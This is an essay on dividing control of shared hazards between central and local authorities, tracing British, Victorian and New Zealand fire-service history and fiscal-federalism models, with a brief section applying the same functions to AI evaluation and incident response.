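# Central or local control of shared hazards, from fire protection to AI incidents

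## Local brigades, national services and the arrangements between them

A shared hazard is a danger that can spread from the party who creates or neglects it to others. A householder who neglects a chimney, for example, puts the whole terrace at risk of fire. Someone therefore has to decide who sets the rules, who inspects, who sends help and who commands the people sent. Countries have given this work to local authorities (the council, board, committee or brigade responsible for one district), to a central authority with power over every district, and to many mixtures of the two. Official inquiries in Britain, Australia and New Zealand have argued over the choice for about a century. Governments now face a similar choice over artificial intelligence, where one company's carelessness can harm organisations that never dealt with it.

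The Great Fire of London of 1666 started from a stray spark at a bakery. According to London Fire Brigade's *Early fire brigades*, it cost an estimated £10 million at a time when the city's annual income was £12,000. The loss led to fire insurance, and from 1680 insurance companies hired Thames watermen to put out fires on their customers' property. Company rules required the crews, on pain of dismissal, to attend every fire they came across, because an unchecked fire could spread through whole streets and reach the company's own customers. Sir Samuel Hoare, the Home Secretary, gave a different account in a Commons debate recorded in Hansard (1938), saying that the watermen attended only buildings that their own office insured. The London Fire Brigade finds little evidence for this. Its account is more convincing because it rests on the companies' rules, while Hoare was telling the House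 an entertaining story before turning to his Bill. If it is right, even companies concerned only with their own policies had to fight fires in buildings they did not insure.

### Prevention and response

Prevention takes place before a fire and consists of rules on walls, materials, exits and stored goods, and inspections to check that owners follow them. Response consists of the alarm, the crews and their engines, and command, which is the power to direct the crews. Water supply belongs to both, because someone must lay the mains and hydrants long before a crew needs them.

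Prevention and response both include some tasks that suit a central authority and others that suit a local one, so the distinction between them does not settle who should do what. A central authority can write a standard for party walls, but an inspector has to know the building. A fire has to be fought within minutes, which requires crews nearby, but a large fire can exhaust the crews of any one town.

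English law combined central and local control early on. Parliament set the rules and the rewards for fighting fires, while each parish kept its own engine and provided the money. In *Filliter v Phippard* (1847), Lord Denman read an Act of 1707 as aimed at three causes of town fires: lack of water, bad party walls (the walls that adjoining houses share) and careless servants. A servant whose negligence started a fire owed £100, which the churchwardens divided among the victims, or went to prison for eighteen months if he could not pay. To get fires put out, Parliament relied on prizes. Under the tariff in vLex's *Mischiefs by Fire Act 1708*, the churchwardens of the parish where the fire broke out paid thirty shillings to the keeper of the first parish engine to arrive, twenty to the second and ten to the third. The waterworks' turncock, who turned on the water, earned ten shillings if his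 water came first into the opened main.

"Inspection" can also mean two things, which are easy to confuse. It can mean examining buildings, as the more responsible British brigades did in factories and theatres after several disasters in the 1890s and 1900s. It can also mean examining the brigades themselves, on behalf of a government that wants to know how well they perform.

### Four arrangements, from least to most central

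**Scattered local control.** Each district decides whether to have a fire brigade and how good it should be. *What Kind of Fire Service?* (Ewen, 2018) describes how Britain left these decisions to local discretion until 1938. Some large cities built full-time services with purpose-built stations and trained specialists, while Sunderland relied on an under-strength police brigade without a steam engine. In 1898 a fire in a draper's shop destroyed much of Sunderland's town centre, causing about £130,000 of damage in a town with a rateable value (the valuation on which the council levied its property tax) of roughly £500,000. When a large fire struck Norwich the same year, the city had one full-time firefighter and 117 police constables liable for fire duty, and private works brigades from nearby had to help.

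**Local services with mutual aid.** Mutual aid is an agreement between separate services to send crews and equipment to one another. Each district keeps its own brigade and chief. Motor fire engines made mutual aid far more useful because they could cover distances that steam engines could not. By the 1930s, borough brigades had agreed to protect rural communities in Leicestershire, Lanarkshire, Norfolk and North Derbyshire. But Hoare told the Commons that, on the evidence from North Derbyshire and elsewhere, councils found joint schemes difficult to run without further legal powers.

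**Local services under a central floor and inspectorate.** The central authority sets a minimum standard, or floor, that local authorities may exceed, and sends inspectors to check whether they meet it. It also needs a way to act on what the inspectors find. It can threaten to withhold a grant, and it can hold a step-in power, which lets it override or replace a local authority that has failed in its duty.

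Under **a single authority**, one body employs the crews, owns the engines and sets the standards for the whole country. Britain did this from 1941 until 1948. Scotland has had a single service since April 2013, and Northern Ireland has one too, while England and Wales still have local services.

The scale describes individual functions better than whole countries. A government can run a national training college while councils run all the fire engines, or set firefighters' pay nationally while local chiefs command. Britain has done both, and its history is the running example here.

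### Britain from parish engines to 1948

London long had parish fire engines and insurance brigades side by side. The parish engines deteriorated. In the 1860s Sir Richard Mayne, the Chief Commissioner of Police, considered them inefficient at great fires and unwanted at small ones, and another witness knew of one bricked up behind a blacksmith's shop. The insurers wanted to stop paying for so many competing crews, and in 1833 ten of their brigades merged into the London Fire Engine Establishment under James Braidwood, who had run Edinburgh's brigade.

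Braidwood died in 1861 when a warehouse wall fell on him at the Tooley Street fire, which took two weeks to bring under control and caused losses of around £2 million. The insurers then told the government they were unwilling to remain responsible for protecting London. Parliament passed a law in 1865, and the publicly run Metropolitan Fire Brigade began in 1866, according to London Fire Brigade's *Metropolitan Fire Brigade*.

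Elsewhere, councils in fast-growing towns such as Manchester, Glasgow and Edinburgh began to take over firefighting in the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries, as industry brought new risks. Many later placed their firefighters inside the police force, largely to save money. From 1856 central government paid a grant towards borough police but not fire brigades, so a council that swore in its firefighters as constables could recover part of the cost. In Ewen's samples of English and Welsh boroughs, police brigades protected 42.7% of boroughs in 1903 and independent professional brigades 12.3%. The police share had fallen to 23.8% by 1920 but was back up to 41.0% by 1932, because councils short of money merged the two services again. The independent share had reached 48.6% by 1932. Central government thus influenced how local firefighting was organised for decades without taking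 any power over it.

The Fire Brigades Act of 1938 made fire protection a legal duty of local councils throughout the country. Samuel Hoare, the Home Secretary, said that only London and one or two Scottish burghs had such a duty before then. He argued that the Act was needed because some districts lacked adequate protection in peacetime and because incendiary bombs might soon fall on all of them. Joseph Westwood, an opposition MP, thought the threat of war was the real reason. The Riverdale Committee, whose report led to the Bill, had proposed joint boards covering the whole country. The councils objected, and the government let them draw up their own schemes for helping one another, but the Home Secretary could step in if they defaulted.

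The Act left a great many authorities in place. Chuter Ede, a later Home Secretary, told the Commons that there were 1,668 in Great Britain, about 1,440 of them in England and Wales (Hansard, 1947). The figures of 1,400 and 1,450 in other accounts seem to refer to England and Wales alone.

Three years later the government took all of them over. In the debate recorded in Hansard (1941), Herbert Morrison, Home Secretary during the Blitz, said that fighting fire had become "a military operation and not a municipal operation". Even a small mobilisation plan could involve 20 or 30 separate authorities, each with its own chief. He had visited a sizeable town whose regular peacetime brigade numbered 30, and knew of another, since heavily bombed, with 10 or 11 professionals. Brigades of that size had too few officers to direct the reinforcements that arrived during a raid. The National Fire Service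 began on 18 August 1941, with 33 fire areas in England and Wales and six in Scotland. Ede later credited its power of central direction with saving Plymouth and Southampton from worse damage.

Morrison had promised to return the service to the councils after the war, but in 1943 he told the House that it must be willing to reconsider in the light of experience. Senior fire officers and the Fire Brigades Union would have preferred regional control. The Fire Services Act of 1947 returned the service to local government, but not to the same local authorities. Ede saw no sense in restoring it to places like the borough of Montgomery, where a local tax of one penny in the pound raised £12. A speaker in the Lords debate in Hansard (1947) explained the government's view that larger units would be more efficient at both firefighting and administration. Counties and county boroughs (large towns with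 the powers of a county) became the new fire authorities, 136 in all on Ewen's figures. Ede set the handover for 1 April 1948 in England and Wales and 16 May in Scotland.

The councils were also inspected annually, had to meet national standards and received a grant covering 25% of the cost. The Act of 1938 had allowed the Home Secretary to take over the duties of a failing authority, but Ede told the Commons that he had given up this power in exchange for the power to withhold the grant. The threat of withholding money was probably better for everyday persuasion, but an authority prepared to lose the grant would still be running its own brigade.

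The table shows who controlled the main functions in England and Wales at each stage. "Standards" here means standards for brigades, not buildings.

| Function | Before 1938 | Act of 1938 | National Fire Service | From 1948 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to provide a brigade | None outside London | Borough and district councils, and London | The State | Counties and county boroughs |
| Standards and inspection | Each council | Home Office | Home Office | Home Office |
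| Crews and engines | Councils, police forces, volunteers | Councils, with mutual aid schemes | The State, through fire areas | Counties and county boroughs |
| Training of officers | Very little | A central training centre, planned | National college | National college, and central standards for training |
| Pay | Each council | Each council | National minimum | National negotiation |
| Command at a fire | Local chief | Local chief | Commander of the fire area | Local chief |

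Fire crews moved to national pay in 1941 and kept it when they returned to the councils. Command remained almost entirely local, and even at the height of central control Morrison thought it "ridiculous" to run the service from Whitehall and insisted that command must be on the ground.

### The same functions for AI

Applying these questions to AI requires a few terms. A model is the trained program behind a chatbot or an automated agent, and a frontier developer is a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models. Evaluation means testing a model for dangerous abilities or behaviour, before or after release, and is the closest AI equivalent to a fire inspection. An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm or acts outside the limits its operator set, and a near-miss is an event that could have become an incident. A government testing institute is a public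 body that evaluates models, such as the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) or CAISSI, a centre in the US Commerce Department that was called CAISI until 2026.

Control of each function in October 2026 is roughly as follows:

- **Rules:** developers write most of the detailed safety rules for their own models, and the European Union and a few American states add legal duties.
- **Inspection:** developers carry out most evaluations themselves, and government institutes test some models, largely by agreement with the companies.
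- **Alarm:** it usually falls to the developer, or to the organisation that has suffered the harm, to report an incident, and whom they must tell depends on where they are.
- **Crews:** the companies involved send their own engineers and security staff, and bring in outside specialists when they choose to.
- **Command:** each company directs the work on its own systems, while governments mostly advise, coordinate and investigate afterwards.

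## How spillovers and local differences shape the choice

To judge which level of government should provide a service, economists usually look at its spillovers and at how much districts differ in what they need. Spillovers are the benefits of one district's precautions, or the harm from its neglect, that fall on other districts. Large spillovers favour central control, because a district that counts only its own benefit will spend too little. The case for local control is stronger when needs differ widely, because the same level of service nationwide will suit few places well.

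### Oates's decentralisation theorem

The economist Wallace Oates stated the case for local control as a theorem in 1972. Suppose that each district's protection benefits only its own residents and costs the same whether a central or a local authority buys it. Then giving each district the level that is efficient for its own residents is at least as good as giving every district the same level. *A Decentralization Theorem of Taxation* (Lipatov and Weichenrieder, 2016) summarises the conditions as no spillovers and no economies of scale. If the best level is the same everywhere, local authorities can choose it and the two systems do equally well. If it differs, a uniform level is wrong for at least one district, so local control does better.

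Oates's argument for local choice depends heavily on two further assumptions. The first is that a central authority would set the same level everywhere. One that knew the right level for each district, and was free to set it, would do just as well as local authorities. The second is that local authorities choose sensibly for their residents. Sunderland's council, with its under-strength police brigade, does not easily fit this assumption.

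Fire protection also fails to meet the conditions on spillovers and costs, because fires cross boundaries and because districts can each keep smaller reserves if they pool them. How far it falls short depends on the fire. A chimney fire seldom spreads beyond its street, while a forest fire can cross several counties. *Assignment of Responsibilities and Fiscal Federalism*, a paper from the Forum of Federations, recommends assigning a service to the lowest level of government whose territory contains both its benefits and its costs. Under this rule, a town could handle its own house fires, but forest fires would need a body covering the whole forest.

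### Two districts and a floor

A small example with illustrative numbers shows how spillovers and local differences trade off. The set-up comes from Besley and Coate (2003), *Centralized versus decentralized provision of local public goods*, and the formulas follow Simpson's (2020) seminar slides of the same title.

Two districts buy amounts of protection g₁ and g₂ at a cost of 1 a unit. District i, whose neighbour is district j, receives a benefit of

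bᵢ[(1 − k) ln gᵢ + k ln gⱼ].

Here bᵢ is the value the district places on protection, and ln is the natural logarithm, so each extra unit adds less than the one before. The spillover share k runs from 0, where residents benefit only from their own district's protection, to 0.5, where they benefit equally from both districts' protection. Let b₁ be 10, for a town full of warehouses, and b₂ be 2, for a farming district.

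A district acting alone buys protection until the benefit of one more unit to its own residents equals the price, which is 1. That benefit is bᵢ(1 − k)/gᵢ, so the district buys bᵢ(1 − k) units. A central authority that must choose the same level g for both districts weighs a total benefit of 12 ln g against a total cost of 2g, so its best choice is 6 units for each district, whatever the spillover.

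Total welfare, the benefits of both districts minus the cost, is

[10(1 − k) + 2k] ln g₁ + [2(1 − k) + 10k] ln g₂ − g₁ − g₂.

With no spillover the districts buy 10 and 2, and welfare is 10 ln 10 + 2 ln 2 − 12 = 12.41. The uniform level gives 12 ln 6 − 12 = 9.50, so local control is better, as Oates's theorem implies. At a spillover share of 0.5 the districts cut their purchases to 5 and 1, because half the benefit of each unit now goes to the neighbour. Welfare falls to 6 ln 5 + 6 ln 1 − 6 = 3.66, while the uniform level still gives 9.50. The two systems give equal welfare at a spillover share of about 0.20.

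Near that tie, a floor does better than either. At a share of 0.2, the districts buy 8 and 1.6 on their own, and welfare is 8.4 ln 8 + 3.6 ln 1.6 − 9.6 = 9.56. Each district's best level is the number in front of its logarithm, 8.4 for the town and 3.6 for the farming district. The town is already close to its best level, so nearly all the shortfall is in the farming district. If the centre sets a floor of 3.6, the town still buys 8 and the farming district rises to 3.6. Welfare becomes 8.4 ln 8 + 3.6 ln 3.6 − 11.6 = 10.48, almost as high as the 10.49 from setting both levels perfectly.

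| Total welfare | k = 0 | k = 0.2 | k = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local choice | 12.41 | 9.56 | 3.66 |
| Uniform level of 6 | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.50 |
| Local choice above the best floor | 12.41 | 10.48 | 9.50 |
| Best level for each district | 12.41 | 10.49 | 9.50 |

To set the floor at 3.6, the centre has to know how much the farming district values protection, how much the town values it, and how much of the benefit spills over. The formula is b₂(1 − k) + b₁k, or 1.6 + 2. The centre cannot simply ask the districts, because the town benefits from its neighbour's protection without paying for it and so has a reason to exaggerate the danger. The farming district has a reason to play it down.

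A rough estimate is good enough. In this example, any floor between 1.6 and about 6.8 beats leaving the districts alone, and any floor between 2.5 and 5 achieves at least three-quarters of the possible gain. Even a floor of 6 gives 9.92, compared with 9.50 for a uniform level of 6, because the town can still buy more. A national standard that also forbids local authorities to go further loses this advantage. This matters in the dispute over whether American federal AI law should be a floor for the states.

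The floor makes the town better off by 1.62 but the farming district worse off by 0.70, because the farming district pays for protection that mostly benefits the town. This may explain why councils resist central standards, and why governments often send money along with them. Suppose instead that the centre sets no floor and pays 25% of each district's costs, the rate of the British grant after 1947. The town then buys 10.67 and the farming district 2.13, and welfare is only 9.81. Five-sixths of the grant goes to the town, which was already buying nearly enough. Britain combined its grant with national standards, and on these numbers the standards were more useful.

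*Tobin Meets Oates* also favours a common central minimum that local authorities can top up, but for a different reason. In its model, people care whether residents of other districts receive a decent level of service, even if no harm crosses the boundary. For a range of such preferences, the minimum with top-ups is more efficient than the other systems the paper compares.

Larger spillovers do not always strengthen the case for the centre. In the example, local districts buy less as k rises, which lowers their welfare. But *Revisiting the "Decentralization Theorem"* (2007) examines cases in which local authorities spend more than the centre would. In those cases, neighbours benefit more from the extra spending when the spillover is larger, which can narrow the centre's advantage. A central authority should therefore check what districts are spending before concluding that a spillover has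 made them neglectful.

### When the centre is a bargain among districts

Besley and Coate doubted that central provision has to be uniform. National governments build more roads in some places than in others, and could do the same with fire stations. A wise and impartial central government could set the best level for each district, so it would never do worse than local control. Besley and Coate therefore looked for the weakness of central control in politics. They replaced the impartial planner with a legislature whose members each represent one district, while taxpayers everywhere share the cost.

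In one version of their model, legislators do not cooperate. Each district's representative has an even chance of assembling the winning coalition and setting the level of protection in both districts. The winning representative counts only the benefits to the home district, which pays only half of every bill, and therefore buys 2bᵢ(1 − k) for that district and 2bᵢk for the other.

With the numbers above and a spillover share of 0.2, the town's representative would buy protection of 16 for the town and 4 for the farming district. The farming district's representative would buy 3.2 for his own district and only 0.8 for the town, which badly needs protection. Average welfare over the two outcomes is 3.30, far below the 9.56 from local choice. At a share of 0.5, average welfare rises to 5.97, because a representative who cares equally about protection in both places has no reason to favour his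 own. That is more than the 3.66 from local choice but well below the 9.50 from the uniform rule. The bargaining legislature does better than local choice only above a share of about 0.41, twice the spillover needed to justify the uniform rule.

In a more cooperative legislature, where representatives look after one another's districts, voters can gain by electing someone who wants more spending than they do, because other districts will pay part of the cost. When every district does this, the legislature spends too much.

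Besley and Coate's conclusion differs most from Oates's when districts are identical. In Oates's framework, even a small spillover then favours central control, because a uniform level suits every district. Besley and Coate found that local control is still better until the spillover is fairly large. Their non-cooperative legislature is an extreme case, because real governments use grant formulas and published standards that limit how far a winning coalition can favour its own districts. Uniform rules therefore have an advantage that Oates's account leaves out, since they are harder to bend in favour of the districts in power.

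### Weakest links and best shots

The example assumes that each district's protection adds at least a little to its neighbour's. Some precautions combine differently. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, noted that economists had usually treated the total supply of a public good as the sum of what each person provides. Water at a large fire works this way, since every pump adds to the flow. Hirshleifer described two other rules for combining contributions.

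For a weakest-link good, the smallest contribution determines how much of the good everyone gets. If a firebreak crosses several farms, a fire will get through at the narrowest stretch, however wide the others are. For a best-shot good, only the largest contribution matters. When several brigades send ladders to a tall building, the crews can reach only as high as the longest one allows.

The weakest-link rule removes Oates's main objection to uniformity. Under this rule, the town and the farming district are protected only up to the lower of their two levels. The farming district will buy no more than 2, and anything the town bought above that would be wasted, so both choose 2 and welfare is 12 ln 2 − 4 = 4.32. The best arrangement is now a uniform level of 6, which gives 9.50. The farming district would lose, but the town would gain enough to pay the district's extra costs and still be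 better off.

The experiments in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) support part of this reasoning. Participants contributed in turn under each rule, and they free rode least on weakest-link goods and most on best-shot goods. A farmer who narrows his part of the firebreak lowers his own protection by as much as anyone else's, so he has little to gain from relying on his neighbours. A brigade that expects another to buy the long ladder can save its money and lose nothing.

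Each type of good therefore needs a different kind of central help. With a weakest-link good, most districts will do their part if they can, and the centre should look for the few that cannot or will not. A borough as poor as Montgomery would have needed money more than orders. With a best-shot good, one provider is enough, but it is hard to get anyone to volunteer. A central authority can buy the ladder, or run a single laboratory to test building materials, and divide the cost among all who benefit.

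### When neglect discourages precaution

In the cases so far, a neighbour's neglect makes a district less safe but doesn't change the value of the district's own precautions. *Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2003) covers a worse case, in which one party's neglect also gives the others less reason to invest in precautions. Its main example is airline baggage checks, where an airline can screen its own bags carefully and still lose an aircraft to a bag transferred from a careless airline. An earlier version of the paper gave fire protection as a problem with a similar structure.

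An example is a terrace of eleven houses (the figures are again illustrative). Every house is worth £100,000 and has a faulty chimney. Over the time a householder expects to live there, his own chimney has a 10% chance of burning his house down. Repairing it costs £6,000 and removes that risk, but doesn't protect him from a fire that starts in another house. Each faulty chimney elsewhere in the terrace has an 8% chance of starting a fire that destroys his house.

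If all ten neighbours have repaired their chimneys, his own repair saves an expected £10,000 and is clearly worth the money. If none of them has, his house has only a 43% chance of escaping fires from all ten of their chimneys (0.92 multiplied by itself ten times). His repair makes a difference only in that 43% of cases, so it saves an expected £4,340, which is less than it costs. A sensible householder whose neighbours have not repaired their chimneys will therefore not repair his own, and his neighbours will make the same choice.

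Kunreuther and Heal found that, across many combinations of cost and risk, identical parties can end up all taking precautions or all going without, and no single party then gains by changing course. They also found cases in which a party's reason to take precautions shrinks almost to nothing as more of the others go without. Neither result requires anyone to be lazy or badly informed, so a leaflet about chimney safety would not help a row of terraced houses.

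A central rule could help even if it didn't cover every house. The repair pays for itself as long as no more than six of the other chimneys are faulty. If an inspector can get four of the eleven chimneys repaired, each of the remaining seven householders has six faulty neighbours and a reason to repair his own. The margin is small in this example, and it disappears if people misjudge the risk. Compulsory building codes are more thorough. Kunreuther and Heal also considered insurance, liability, fines, subsidies and third-party inspection, all of which can make a careless party bear more of the harm it causes.

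### Who pays for American wildfires

In Besley and Coate's model, districts ask for too much when others pay. Wildfire protection in the western United States is a good place to test this, because the federal government pays for much of the firefighting while local governments decide where people may build. Many large fires start on federal land, where federal agencies bear the cost. A federal programme also repays states and local agencies 75% of their firefighting costs on qualifying large fires. In 2006 the inspector general of the US Department of Agriculture objected that federal agencies had no power to regulate the development they were paying to protect.

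Baylis and Boomhower (2019), in *Moral Hazard, Wildfires, and the Economic Incidence of Natural Disasters*, estimated how much this arrangement is worth to homeowners. Moral hazard is the tendency to take more risk when someone else will bear the cost. They got spending records from six federal and state agencies, many through public records requests, and linked 4,581 fires to 9.1 million homes in eleven western states. The fires cost $10.5 billion to fight.

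Land near homes may differ from remote land in ways that also affect the cost of fires, so Baylis and Boomhower compared fires in the same national forest that happened to start at different distances from homes, and controlled for slope, vegetation, weather and season. They estimate that a fire that started within five kilometres of a home would have cost about 70% less if there had been no homes within 25 kilometres. The pattern held when they kept only fires started by lightning, whose location does not depend on where people light campfires.

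The cost of fighting a fire rose quickly with the first few homes threatened and then levelled off. A fire threatening 300 homes cost about five times as much as one with no homes nearby, and a fire threatening more than 10,000 cost about six and a half times as much. Bulldozers and aircraft are expensive to send but can protect a large settlement almost as easily as a small one. The cost per home is therefore highest where a few houses stand far apart in fire-prone areas.

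Baylis and Boomhower then estimated the present value of the expected cost of protecting each home in all future fires. This is the implicit subsidy, because the homeowner doesn't pay for the protection. When only the direct cost of fighting fires is counted, the subsidy was below $500 for half of the homes and above $12,700 for 1%. When the cost of keeping crews ready and federal grants to states are included, the top 1% received more than 19.6% of the value of their homes. The average was 36% in the riskiest and most thinly settled places, which have about 11,000 homeowners. The journal version, *The Economic Incidence of Wildfire Suppression in the United States* (2023), also concludes that the subsidy can exceed 20% of a home's value.

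The effect on building is much less certain, because Baylis and Boomhower calculated it rather than observed it. They knew of no part of the country where crews don't try to save homes, so they had no area for comparison. Instead they assumed, from earlier research, that a 1% rise in the cost of a home reduces the number people want by 1%. They also assumed that builders could supply any number of homes at the same cost. On that basis, they estimated that free protection had increased the number of homes in areas with an appreciable fire hazard by 2.3%, or about 84,000, and by up to 27% in the costliest places. The study is good evidence that local building decisions impose large costs on federal taxpayers, but weak evidence of how many homes would have gone elsewhere if local people had paid for protection.

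One objection to making local taxpayers pay for fire protection is that they could not afford a rare large fire. In the summer of 2000, crews spent $71 million on the Clear Creek Fire in central Idaho, which threatened several populated valleys and the town of Salmon. Divided among 3,000 households (an illustrative number), the bill would have been almost $24,000 each. A fire of nearly the same size in similar country farther west cost about half a million dollars, because the authorities mostly watched it and let it burn. If Salmon had faced the full bill, it might have had to choose between bankruptcy and going without help.

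The reply is a convincing argument against billing a district after a fire, but it does not rule out charging for the risk beforehand. A central fund could collect a premium every year and pay out after the rare disaster, as an insurer does. Baylis and Boomhower proposed a fee on new homes in undeveloped or sparsely developed areas, equal to the expected cost of protecting them. Local governments could instead repay federal agencies a larger share of the costs and recover the money through property taxes, while dispatchers continued to send crews across the whole West. Under either plan, the people who decide where to build would bear more of the cost without having to fight the fire alone.

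From 2014, California charged homeowners in the state's fire protection area about $150 a year. The fee was unpopular, and the state suspended it in 2017. Because everyone paid the same amount, the fee gave people no reason to build in safer places. A fee based on risk would fall most heavily on poorer areas, since Baylis and Boomhower found larger subsidies in low-income parts of the West. They suggested exempting existing homes, which would spare current residents and still influence new building.

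A charge for firefighting would also leave out much of the harm. The U.S. Department of the Interior (2023) cites a Headwaters Economics estimate that firefighting accounts for only about 9% of the total cost of wildfires. The rest includes damage to health, water supplies and local businesses. A district could pay its full share of the firefighting bill without covering the harm that smoke from its fires does to people downwind.

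## How official inquiries divided powers over fire

Governments have often waited for a disaster before dividing up powers over fire, then appointed an inquiry and adopted part of its advice. They have rarely measured spillovers first. The inquiries had to settle details that economic models leave out, such as who may enter a farmer's land to clear it and who pays when a council does nothing.

### Victoria's forests in 1939

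On Friday 13 January 1939, separate fires across the Australian state of Victoria merged in a violent wind. The fires that summer killed 71 people and burned 69 sawmills and millions of acres of forest. The state government appointed a judge, Leonard Stretton, to hold a Royal Commission, a formal public inquiry. He began hearing witnesses on 31 January and finished in April.

The Royal Commission (1939) found that a few public bodies held nearly all the forest, and that each had set its fire policy to suit its main business. Water authorities wanted clean water and left their catchments in a state that endangered the surrounding forest. Foresters wanted to keep every tree. Each group saw the other as the source of danger. Farmers living beside the forests could not get either group to protect them, so some lit illegal fires to clear the land themselves, which put everyone else at risk.

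In one class of forest, the law made fire prevention almost impossible. The Forests Commission, the state's forestry body, controlled the trees there, but the grass belonged to the Minister of Lands. Clearing a firebreak usually destroys grass, so the Commission could not lawfully do it without the Minister's consent. The Lands Department thought it couldn't act either, because most of what grew there belonged to the Commission. The department had no fire policy and no staff to carry one out. Its grazing licences required holders to put out any fire, but nobody checked whether they did, and the department's Secretary said he had never cancelled a licence for breaking this condition.

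State bodies already controlled most of this land, so the main problem was that no one had power over fire across all of them, rather than local control. Stretton wrote that Victoria had "no paramount fire authority" and should create one without delay.

The rules on lighting fires had the opposite fault of being too uniform. The government usually proclaimed a single danger period for every area it wanted to cover, even though some high country was hard to burn in summer while the plains were dangerously dry. Country people thought the rule unreasonable and broke it. Oates's theorem describes the loss from applying one rule to places with different needs, and disobedience made that loss worse.

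### Stretton's scheme

Stretton proposed a State Fire Authority made up of nominees from the Forests Commission, the municipalities and the two kinds of volunteer brigade. Country fire brigades protected defined areas, mostly towns, and received regular grants, while bush fire brigades worked in the countryside and relied largely on donations. He did not want any department, or combination of departments, to gain control of the authority. In each district, the municipal engineer would be responsible for prevention and the brigades for fighting fires.

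| Function | State Fire Authority | Local authority |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Sets general policy and divides the state into fire zones | The engineer makes the local plan, with the brigade's advice |
| Lighting fires | Fixes the period of total prohibition in each zone | Fixes the period when people need a permit, and issues the permits |
| Clearing land | Hears appeals from private landholders | Orders occupiers to clear dangerous land, or clears it and charges them |
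| Safety at mills and other forest businesses | Writes the rules, and can have a persistent offender's licence cancelled | Brigade members serve as inspectors, alongside police and forest officers |
| Fighting fires | Organises, recruits and disciplines brigades | Brigades fight the fires, inside and outside the forests |
| Extreme danger | Declares an acute danger period, which stops all milling and all open fires | Takes on mill workers who have volunteered for fire duty |

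Stretton gave the state authority a power to override local policy, but only where that policy had been shown to be "inadequate, dangerous or otherwise objectionable". "Otherwise objectionable" could cover almost anything, and Stretton did not name a court or minister to judge whether the test had been met. Still, the wording puts the burden of proof on the state authority.

His other step-in powers were more precise. If the engineer failed in his fire duties, or someone prevented him from doing them, the state authority could give those duties to another person at the council's expense. The engineer would keep the rest of his job. In a district without a brigade, the president of the municipality would have to call a public meeting to form one. If nobody came forward, the municipality or the state authority could hire help at the municipality's expense. These powers would have got the work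 done, unlike Britain's later threat to withhold a grant.

As well as setting minimum rules, the state authority could shorten a local permit period that it considered oppressive. After seeing how people treated the statewide bans, Stretton probably feared excessive rules almost as much as weak ones.

Under Stretton's proposals, public departments would keep running their own forests. Each answered to Parliament, directly or indirectly, and he strongly opposed giving one department authority over another in matters of fire. He made an exception where forest threatened nearby settlement. There, the department would have to clear a margin up to half a mile wide, and the local authority would decide how much clearing was needed. A council could then give orders to a state department on the strip where fire was most likely to cross between forest and settlement. Farmers next to the forest would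 have the same duty in return.

This fits the economics of spillovers well, but the margin was too narrow for the fires of 1939. By Stretton's own account, those fires lit the forest six or seven miles ahead of the main front, so what a department did deep inside its forest could endanger a distant town. For the forest interior, he proposed only an expert committee with no power to command. He left most of the departments' separate policies alone, although he had largely blamed those policies for the disaster. He wrote that the state could take other measures if a department proved unfit.

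The acute danger period was Stretton's strongest answer to this objection, because its ban on lighting fires would apply in every zone, including forests. He was sure that it would have saved the lives of mill workers and their families in January 1939. It might well have helped, since men working at an isolated mill are in more danger than men ready for a fire. But many of the fires had been burning since December, and the ban would not have put them out.

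### Why the Country Fire Authority came late

Stretton's report reached the Victorian Parliament on 28 June 1939. According to The Conversation (2019), Alfred Lind, the Deputy Premier and Minister for Forests, led a savage attack on the report, which had criticised his department. The Labor opposition proposed a motion of no confidence over the government's inaction but lost on a party vote.

Victoria's Forests Bushfire Heritage's *Judge Stretton & the CFA* also gives the outbreak of war in September as a reason for the delay. The war may have taken up ministers' time, but it later helped Stretton's case. In the summer of 1943–44, bushfires killed 51 people, ten of them volunteers from a single brigade at Wangaratta. In February a fire spread to the open-cut coal mine at Yallourn and threatened the power station beside it, causing blackouts across the state that stopped work in the cities.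 Politicians had treated bushfires as a rural problem, but now factories making war supplies needed electricity, and many of the men who would have volunteered to fight fires were away.

The government asked Stretton to hold a second Royal Commission, and in his report he referred back to the advice the government had ignored. Long negotiations followed with the bodies representing the two kinds of brigade. Parliament passed the Bill for a Country Fire Authority on 6 December 1944, the authority's board first met in January 1945, and the Act took effect in April.

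The new arrangement followed Stretton's scheme in several ways. Forestry had two seats on the board. Each country municipality had to appoint an officer who could permit fires and order people to remove hazards, much like the engineer in Stretton's scheme. The Forests Commission kept responsibility for fires on public land, about a third of the state.

Parliament went further than Stretton had proposed in 1939 by bringing urban brigades and rural bush fire brigades into a single Country Fire Authority. His report proposed that the two work together as separate bodies, although *Judge Stretton & the CFA* describes a single country fire service as one of his key recommendations. He thought the bush fire brigades had earned their independence and should not come "under the authority of a stranger". Most brigades did join, but the merger caused the resentment he had expected. Some rural brigades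 were so angry that they proposed an alliance with the Forests Commission instead, and the new board began with two chief officers, one for urban brigades and one for rural.

### New Zealand's central council

In New Zealand, the argument started over money. Under an Act of 1926, insurance companies had to help pay for a town's brigade only if the town handed it to an independent fire board. The insurers then paid nearly half the cost on average. In 1937 the country had only 55 fire districts with boards. Another 75 towns ran municipal brigades without help from the insurers, though 40 of them were large enough to apply for a board.

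The Inspector of Fire Brigades' *Fire Brigades of the Dominion* (1937) explains why so many councils turned the money down. They did not want to give up control of their brigades to a board, and they feared that it would spend more than they had. The law would also have required them to pay whatever the board demanded, however bad the town's finances were that year.

The Inspector, who supervised the fire boards, accepted that the wish for control deserved consideration. He had less sympathy with complaints about cost. Spending nearly always rose after a board took over, but usually because the council had put off buying equipment for years. Volunteers were making up part of the shortfall. In one small town they had bought a fire engine and later a pump, almost entirely with money they had raised.

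To reassure the councils, he suggested capping each new district's spending. A board could exceed the cap only if the council, the insurers and the Minister all agreed. This would have protected councils from surprise bills, but it would also have let any one of the three block an improvement, including the council and the insurers, who would have to pay for it.

The Inspector's best evidence for shared funding was a comparison over seven years. In the districts with boards, fire losses and the insurers' contributions together came to 36.11% of premium income, while in the rest of the country losses alone came to 52.34%. He concluded that the contributions had more than paid for themselves. That may be true, but the rest of the country included farms and villages with no brigade as well as towns with municipal brigades. The figures therefore suggest that a well-equipped brigade was worth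 the money, but they don't show that a board ran one better than a council would have with the same budget.

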